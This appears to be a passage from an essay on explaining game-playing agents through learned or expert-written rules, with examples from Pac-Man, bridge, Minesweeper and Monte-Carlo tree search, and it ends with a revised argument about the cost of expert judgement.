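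A rule learned from an agent may describe a bad habit. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) test for this by making the agent obey the rule and checking whether its results improve. Their system, LEGIBLE, first extracts rules about what an agent does or avoids. In one Pac-Man level, for example, the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction.

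LEGIBLE then generalises the rules using hand-written relations. In Pac-Man, these relations rotate a rule by 90 degrees, so the rule about north also produces rules about east, south and west. Finally, the agent plays with the new rules enforced. If its average reward rises significantly, the agent had learned to act well in one situation but had not applied the same idea in similar ones.

Between 8% and 16% of the rule sets revealed such a weakness in six Pac-Man levels, and between 5% and 16% did in five driving tasks. The significance test allows up to 5% false alarms, so the lowest result could be due to chance. Random rule sets revealed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE did in three of the driving tasks, perhaps because the hand-written relations suited those tasks less well.

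Combining the useful rules had a larger effect, raising the average reward in the full-sized Pac-Man level with capsules from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6. Training the agent for twice as long gave an average of 1,552.4. This is good evidence that the rules contained useful advice, but it does not show that they explain the original agent's choices, because the rules that helped most were the ones the agent had failed to learn.

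LEGIBLE's use of symmetry could also reduce the work of checking CueTip. A pool table is symmetrical, so a shot and its mirror image, with the sidespin reversed, should have the same rule values. A programmer could check this on thousands of shots without an expert judging any of them. The test would find a function that measures from the wrong corner of the table, but it would miss one whose values are reversed, since both shots would get the same wrong value.

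### How much of an agent's behaviour learned rules capture

Learned rules can look sensible and still cover little of what an agent does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that searches for short logical rules consistent with examples. In one task, two robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. The researchers described each situation through hand-designed concepts, such as what the robot is carrying and how far away a wanted shelf is. One learned rule is to move forward when the robot is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north.

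Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules imply the action that the agent actually took. In the warehouse, this figure rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. Even at that peak, the rules left more than 70% of the agent's actions unexplained, although a reader might find every rule convincing. The measure is also generous because it ignores cases in which a rule implies an action that the agent did not take, so a rule to move forward in every situation would score 100% for that action.

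Rules can follow an agent more closely if they do not have to use human concepts. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) made small rule-based copies of agents that choose continuous quantities, as a pool player chooses speed and spin. Each rule covers a region of possible states and gives a formula for the action. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the original agent. In one region, the push is 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity, both scaled between 0 and 1.

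With these ranges, the first formula always gives a push in one direction and the second in the other, which makes the copy easier to understand. But the boundaries between the regions are weighted sums of position and velocity, and the reader has to work out what they mean. In nine control tasks, ORCAID generally imitated the agents at least as well as the other rule-based methods and with fewer numbers. The warehouse rules have the opposite problem, since they use familiar concepts but miss most of the agent's actions.

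Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate the copies. The models rated ORCAID above ordinary decision trees in seven of the nine tasks and were evenly split on the other two. The researchers left testing whether people understand the rules to future work. A pool player would probably find "the cut angle is large" clearer than a weighted sum of ball positions, however accurate.

### Five rules from a bridge program

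The best results may come from having a program find the rules and an expert rewrite them. Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model*, tried this in bridge, a card game in which two pairs of partners bid to name the trump suit and promise to win a number of tricks. They studied one difficult decision. West opens with a high bid of four spades. North doubles, which raises the stakes and shows a strong hand, and East passes. South must then pass or bid.

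The researchers used simulations to find whether passing or bidding was better for each of 1,000 South hands. For each hand, they generated 1,000 deals of the other cards and used a program to work out the scores as if every player could see all the cards. This is unrealistic but gives a good estimate. They left out 39 unclear cases. Of the remaining 961 hands, passing was better for 623 and bidding for 338.

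A learning program turned these examples into a decision tree with 15 nodes, which the experts still found hard to read. They translated it into ordinary language, removed tests with little support and merged overlapping ranges. The result was five rules, in which an ace is worth 4 points, a king 3, a queen 2 and a jack 1. South should bid:

1. with no spades
2. with at least six cards in another suit, or at least 16 points
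3. with one spade, suits of 5-4-3-1 or 5-5-2-1 cards, and 6 to 15 points
4. with two spades, suits of 5-5-2-1 cards, and 7 to 15 points
5. with two spades, suits of 5-4-2-2 cards, and 11 to 15 points

Otherwise, South should pass. These rules gave the right answer for 90.6% of the 961 hands, compared with 64.8% for always passing. The 90.6% may be slightly too high, because the tree was trained on many of the same hands. It is probably close, though, since trees of this kind averaged 89.8% on hands not used in training.

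The rules are wrong for about 90 of the hands. One hand in the paper, with three spades, five hearts and 8 points, is labelled "bid", but none of the five rules applies to it, so following them means passing. A player can see why the mistake happens, which may make it easier to correct.

This method reduced the experts' work but did not eliminate it. Before the program could learn, the experts had to write 17 rules for West's bid and three for North's double, then revise them after looking at sample deals. Programmers also had to code concepts such as points and the number of cards in a suit, but bridge players define these precisely, so there was little room for the code to differ from what players mean. The accuracy figure applies to the rules as the experts rewrote them, so it would reflect any accuracy lost in the rewriting.

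Ventos and colleagues then reran the learning programs with only the concepts the experts had used in their five rules. One program's accuracy on new hands rose from 84.4% to 88.2%, and its average number of rules fell from 47 to 20. The decision trees became smaller too, but their accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.3%. The experts seem to have contributed most by deciding which concepts mattered, as with the bad bishop.

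### An agent that writes its own rulebook

A language model can also learn a game by playing it and writing down what it finds. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, gave a small language model the list of possible actions in a game but not the rules. After playing, the model wrote or revised a rulebook and a playbook of advice. In later games, it used both to predict the result of each possible action and choose one. The researchers also trained the model on whether it won or lost.

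The agent's success rate was 97% in Frozen Lake, where it has to cross a grid without falling into holes, and 84% in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In Minesweeper, it was 54%, compared with 26% for the same model given the correct rules but no training. The agent had also learned from its wins and losses, so this comparison does not show that its own rulebook was better than the correct rules. A fairer comparison is with a version that trained without a rulebook, which hardly improved. A version that wrote the rulebook only once improved at first and then got worse.

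This method needs no expert and no rule functions. Some of the playbook's advice would help a beginner. For example, if a number equals the count of unopened squares around it, all of those squares must contain mines.

But the agent can write things that are false. Wang and colleagues describe the Minesweeper rulebook as remarkably accurate, yet it contains at least two mistakes. A player wins by opening all the safe squares, which leaves the three mines covered, but according to the rulebook no unopened squares remain after a win. The rulebook also describes a 0 as giving no direct information about mines, although a 0 means that no neighbouring square has one.

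In another published example, the agent correctly reasons that it will win by opening the last safe square and leaving the mines covered, which contradicts the rulebook's description of a finished board. An agent can therefore play well despite a false statement in its rulebook, just as CueTip's surrogate could play well with a reversed function. If a player asked for the rules behind a move and was shown the relevant rulebook page, the explanation might be both false and unfaithful to the agent's reasoning. Checking a rulebook is easier than writing one, and anyone who knows Minesweeper could check its rules. The playbook's strategic advice would be harder to check.

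### Explaining the search without any expert rules

All of these methods produce some kind of rule, but a program can also explain a move without one. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains moves using records from the search. Monte-Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, with more simulations for moves that seem promising, and recording how often each move leads to a win. The researchers wrote templates that turn these records into sentences. They built the system into Ludii, a collection of more than 1,400 games, and the same templates work for all of them.

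In one example from Breakthrough, the race between two sets of pieces, the program estimated that its chosen move would win 87% of the time, 13 percentage points more than the next best. Three other moves did better on average over all simulated positions, but the chosen move was by far the best when the program counted only simulations where it answered the same opposing move. A player could conclude that the chosen move is a good reply to this particular opposing move but not a good move in general.

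This is informative and probably faithful, since the figures come from the search that chose the move. But it doesn't tell the player why the reply is good. An expert might explain that the reply blocks the opponent's most advanced piece, which the player could remember for the next game. Kowalski and colleagues also find their text repetitive and too technical, and suggest using a language model to rewrite it.

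The templates can also mislead. In a position from Gomoku, a game about getting five stones in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning. The explanation described 89 other moves as a "highly likely win", including one with an estimate of 100%. The search had spent 1,111 of its 4,671 simulations on the chosen move and had 220 others to consider, so some of those estimates may have come from one or two lucky games. The numbers were right, but "highly likely win" described them wrongly. Even without expert rules, somebody had to decide which words to use for each number, and could choose the wrong ones.

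### The argument that survives

Step 1 of the original argument holds only for explanations that cite expert rules, and the search explanations show that there are others. Step 2 is too strong. Language models can apply rules or write functions for them, and learning programs can find useful rules that nobody had written down. A more defensible version is:

1. To explain a choice faithfully through an expert's concept, a program needs a measurement of that concept, and the measurement must have influenced the choice.
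2. A person, a language model or a learning program can supply the measurement, but someone who understands the concept has to check that the words match it.
3. The rules of the game can settle some concepts, such as whether a piece attacks a square. For the others, such as whether a position is difficult for the opponent, checking requires expert judgement.
4. Therefore, explaining more of an agent's play through concepts of this second kind costs more expert judgement, though it may not cost more coding.

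In this version, some rules take much less work than the original argument implies. A language model could probably write the function for the cut angle in seconds, and an expert could check it in minutes. Rules for safety shots would still take a lot of work, whoever wrote the code, because experts would first have to agree on what makes a position difficult and for which players.

Step 2 may not hold for long either. If a language model's comparisons of pool shots agreed with experts' as often as the experts agreed with each other, the model could do most of the checking, and experts would only need to review a sample.
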